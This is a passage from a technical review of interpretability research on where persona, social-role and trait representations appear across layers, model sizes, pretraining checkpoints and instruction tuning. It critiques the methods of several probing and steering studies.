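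The Gemma pair is the best test of whether the signal needs a fixed number of layers, because the smaller model has 18 layers and the larger one 28. If the signal needed six layers, it would appear a third of the way up the smaller model but only about a fifth of the way up the larger one. The two curves rise at similar relative depths, which favours relative depth as the better scale. However, a fifth of the way up is about layer 4 in the smaller model and layer 6 in the larger one, and with only 60 statements, an accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of about five percentage points. The comparison makes a large effect of size unlikely between 2 and 8 billion parameters, but it could easily miss a delay of one layer.

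Kozlowski and colleagues found that a gap between liberal and conservative judgements emerges by about 40 to 50 percent of the depth across a much wider range of sizes, from 4 to 70 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 4B, that depth is around layers 14 to 17. In an 80-layer model, the same layers would be only about a fifth of the way up, well before the gap emerges. The researchers trained probes at just seven depths per model, which is enough to tell 20 percent from 40 but too coarse to reveal small differences between sizes. Relative depth therefore seems to be a better scale than layer number for political judgements too.

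### Social roles in models of up to 70 billion parameters

Qin and colleagues repeated their study of 75 roles with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, using the same prompts and questions. Before looking at the results, they chose one layer of each larger model for the main analysis, at the same relative depth as layer 18 in the 8B model from the same family. In the table, the layer counts for the two 8B models are inferred from the layers Qin and colleagues list, and the last row is calculated from the average scores of the five levels.

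| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with all five levels in order | 30 of 36 | 59 of 64 | 27 of 32 | 80 of 80 |
| Main layer | 18 | 32 | 18 | 45 |
| Rank correlation with level | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.966 |
| Variance along the main direction | 52.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 31.2% |
| Participation ratio | 3.39 | 4.42 | 5.03 | 8.56 |
| Gap between institutions and nations, as a share of the full range | 2.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 6.9% |

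In both large models, the levels stay in order across a greater share of the layers. For Llama-3.1-70B, this may be partly because institutions and nations, which are almost tied in the 8B models, are further apart and so less likely to swap places. The rank correlation, which depends less on that gap, barely changes with size.

The participation ratio estimates how many directions the roles vary along. With $\lambda_k$ for the variance along the $k$-th principal component, it is

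$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4, while one with 70 percent of the variance and three with 10 percent each give about 1.9. The ratio rises with size in both families. In the large models, social scale is still close to the main difference between roles, but other differences account for more of the variation than they do in smaller models.

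This increase isn't separate evidence from the fall in the main direction's share, because the largest component dominates the ratio's formula. In Qwen3-8B, a share of 52.6 percent limits the ratio to at most 3.6. Model family also matters, since Llama-3.1-8B has a higher ratio than Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters. Within Llama-3.1-70B, the main direction's share ranges from 29 to 68 percent across layers, far more than the difference between the two Llama models at their main layers. Qin and colleagues note that their comparisons don't isolate parameter count from other differences between the models.

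Llama-3.1-70B has the five levels in order from its first layer, so early ordering is not unique to small models, and having few layers can't explain it. The 70B model's rank correlation is at least 0.938 at every layer and 0.966 at layer 45, so later layers improve the ordering very little. Both 8B models first have the levels in order at layer 3, which is later than in the 70B model both by layer number and as a fraction of depth.

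In the 70B model, the ordering appears after a single layer, which can do little more than look up words and mix in some of their context. The ordering there may therefore come only from the vocabulary of the answers. The ordering at layer 3 in the 8B models could have the same source, which makes that result less impressive. If so, the ordering could appear earlier in the 70B model just because its answers differ more in vocabulary between levels.

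A researcher could test this by running the 70B model's answers through Llama-3.1-8B and averaging the activations as before. If the levels were then in order from the first layer of the 8B model, the difference between the two models would come from what they write, not from how they process roles.

### Models below 4 billion parameters

Few studies have probed for personas layer by layer in models of this size. Poonia and Jain and *As X, Do Y* intervened on such models but didn't test which layers a probe could read the persona from. Harada and Hamada's three smaller models provide the clearest layer-by-layer curves, although those models were recognizing traits in statements rather than adopting a persona.

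An informal experiment on Llama-3.2-3B looked for information about the user's age instead, using 600 conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote to resemble those of children, adolescents, adults and older adults. The experimenter added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained probes on the final token at each of the 28 layers. Accuracy rose towards the middle layers and then stayed high. The added words cause the model to gather clues about age at that token, so the results don't show where the model would represent age in an ordinary conversation. The clues may also be mostly vocabulary, such as dinosaurs for children and retirement for older adults.

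When asked directly for the user's age group, the model overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the conversation. Adding the probe's direction for the correct group at layer 20 improved its answers. So age was easy to read from the activations, but the model used that information poorly when asked.

Wang (2025), in *The Geometry of Persona*, studied personality in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in this report with published results on personality. Wang froze the first 20 of its 24 layers and trained only the last four, along with two small networks that read the final layer's activations. One of these networks predicts Big Five scores. Wang based this choice on the hypothesis that abstract traits form in the upper layers while the lower ones handle syntax and basic meaning.

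This design assumes that traits form late, so it can't test whether they do. The frozen layers still process the text, and a trait could already be readable at layer 2 and remain in the residual stream through the final layer. Wang reports that layer-by-layer probing found personality in layers 18 to 24, but the paper contains no probe results for individual layers. Steering with a villain persona worked best at layers 14 to 16, below that range and inside the frozen part. Since steering often works best in the middle of a network, this result doesn't show where the trait forms either. Fitting a linear probe at each layer of the original model would directly test whether traits form late.

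The paper's accuracy figure is also hard to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions have a mean squared error of 0.011. Wang equates this with about 99 percent accuracy, but it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1. The paper doesn't compare this error with the error from predicting the average score for every character, and the scores it treats as correct come from another language model.

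Behavioural evidence suggests that very small models play personas poorly. *Profile-LLM* (2025) tested several kinds of prompt for bringing out personality traits, and all of them worked poorly in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-1B. In Gemma-1B they even lowered the trait scores. The paper suggests that small models may lack an internal representation of personality. But a model can represent a trait without being able to write in character, and Harada and Hamada's probes could read traits in a 2B model. Within a model series, fixed prompts became less effective as size decreased, but prompts optimized for each model did not, so the choice of prompt seems to explain at least part of the poor performance.

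Weak role-playing also makes layer sweeps harder to interpret. If a 1B model's answers barely change with the persona, the behavioural distances between personas will be mostly noise, so no layer could correlate well with them, even one that represented the personas perfectly.

*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) probed still smaller models, from the GPT-2 family, for the type of task (sentiment, arithmetic or question answering) rather than for personas. In gpt2-medium, probe accuracy climbs sharply after the midpoint and levels off in the final layers, whereas in distilgpt2 it peaks in the middle. Depth profiles can therefore differ even within one model family. Relative depth is also a crude measure for distilgpt2, which has only six layers.

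### Persona vectors during pretraining

All of these comparisons use finished models, whereas *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Models haven't learned to follow system prompts during pretraining, so the researchers described a character called Alex, for example as malicious or as kind, and had the model continue a sentence about him finding a neighbour's lost wallet. Another model scored the continuations for the trait and coherence, and only those that passed both tests contributed to the persona vector. The researchers then steered the same checkpoint with the vector to see whether the trait became stronger.

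Steering worked after only 0.22 percent of the training tokens, though not equally well for every persona. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the differences to how common and simple each trait is in the training text. This explanation is plausible but hard to establish from four personas.

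The onsets also depend on the model's ability to write. A checkpoint that can't produce a coherent joke yields no humour vector, so a persona may form before the method can detect it. At the earliest usable checkpoint, the vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final vectors, an angle of more than 70 degrees. They are much closer to the final vectors than random directions would be in a space with thousands of dimensions, but still far from their final form.

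These results concern early training, not early layers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used one fixed layer for each persona, either 16 or 20, which is at least halfway up OLMo-3-7B's 32 layers. After 0.22 percent of training, the evil persona might have been readable from layer 3 or only from layer 15, and that starting layer could have changed later in training. A persona learned late in training might also be readable very early in the layers. For example, if a model learned a new slang word for a type of person near the end of training, that persona might be readable from the word's embedding. To relate when a persona emerges in training to the layer where it emerges, a researcher would need to measure every layer at every checkpoint, which for this model means 544 measurements per persona instead of 17.

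### Before and after instruction tuning

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used vectors from the pretraining checkpoints to steer three later versions of OLMo-3-7B. The developers had trained these in sequence, first on example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check. Even vectors from early checkpoints steered the final version, though those from later checkpoints generally had larger effects. Steering towards impoliteness weakened after training on example answers, while steering towards evil and sycophancy did so only after training on preferences.

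A replication on Apertus-8B gave broadly similar results from its earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4 percent of training. But vectors for evil extracted before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned version, so early vectors don't always work on the tuned model. Like Lu and colleagues' comparison of the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, the study supports the view that much of what instruction tuning adjusts is already present in the base model. Because the study used only one layer per persona, it can't show whether tuning moves persona information to earlier or later layers.

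Robbani reports similar results for Qwen3-8B-Base and its two further-trained versions. These results come closer to a comparison across depth, but they concern matches with human opinion rather than the personas' behaviour.

*Personality Vector* (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with copies fine-tuned on particular personalities. On the same questionnaire items, the cosine similarity between the models' activations fell steadily with depth, in some cases more sharply after layer 16. Changes accumulate in the residual stream, so similarity could fall with depth even if fine-tuning changed every layer equally. The result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning mainly changes the later layers.

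In the same paper, a model prompted to have a personality and one fine-tuned to have it have very similar activations at every layer, with cosines above 0.90. A large component shared by all activations could produce such high values even for different personalities. Comparing the fine-tuned model with one prompted to have the opposite personality would show how much of the similarity is specific to the personality.

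A fair comparison of base and tuned models also needs the same prompt format for both. In OLMo-3-7B, persona vectors for evil taken from character descriptions, dialogues and stories have cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, although each can steer the model in the other formats. Using a story for the base model and a system prompt for the tuned one could therefore make their persona vectors differ because of format alone. All four models in Qin and colleagues' study and all seven in Harada and Hamada's are instruction-tuned. Rewriting the 75 social roles as third-person descriptions and running them through both Qwen3-8B and its base version would show whether the ordering at layer 3 exists before instruction tuning.
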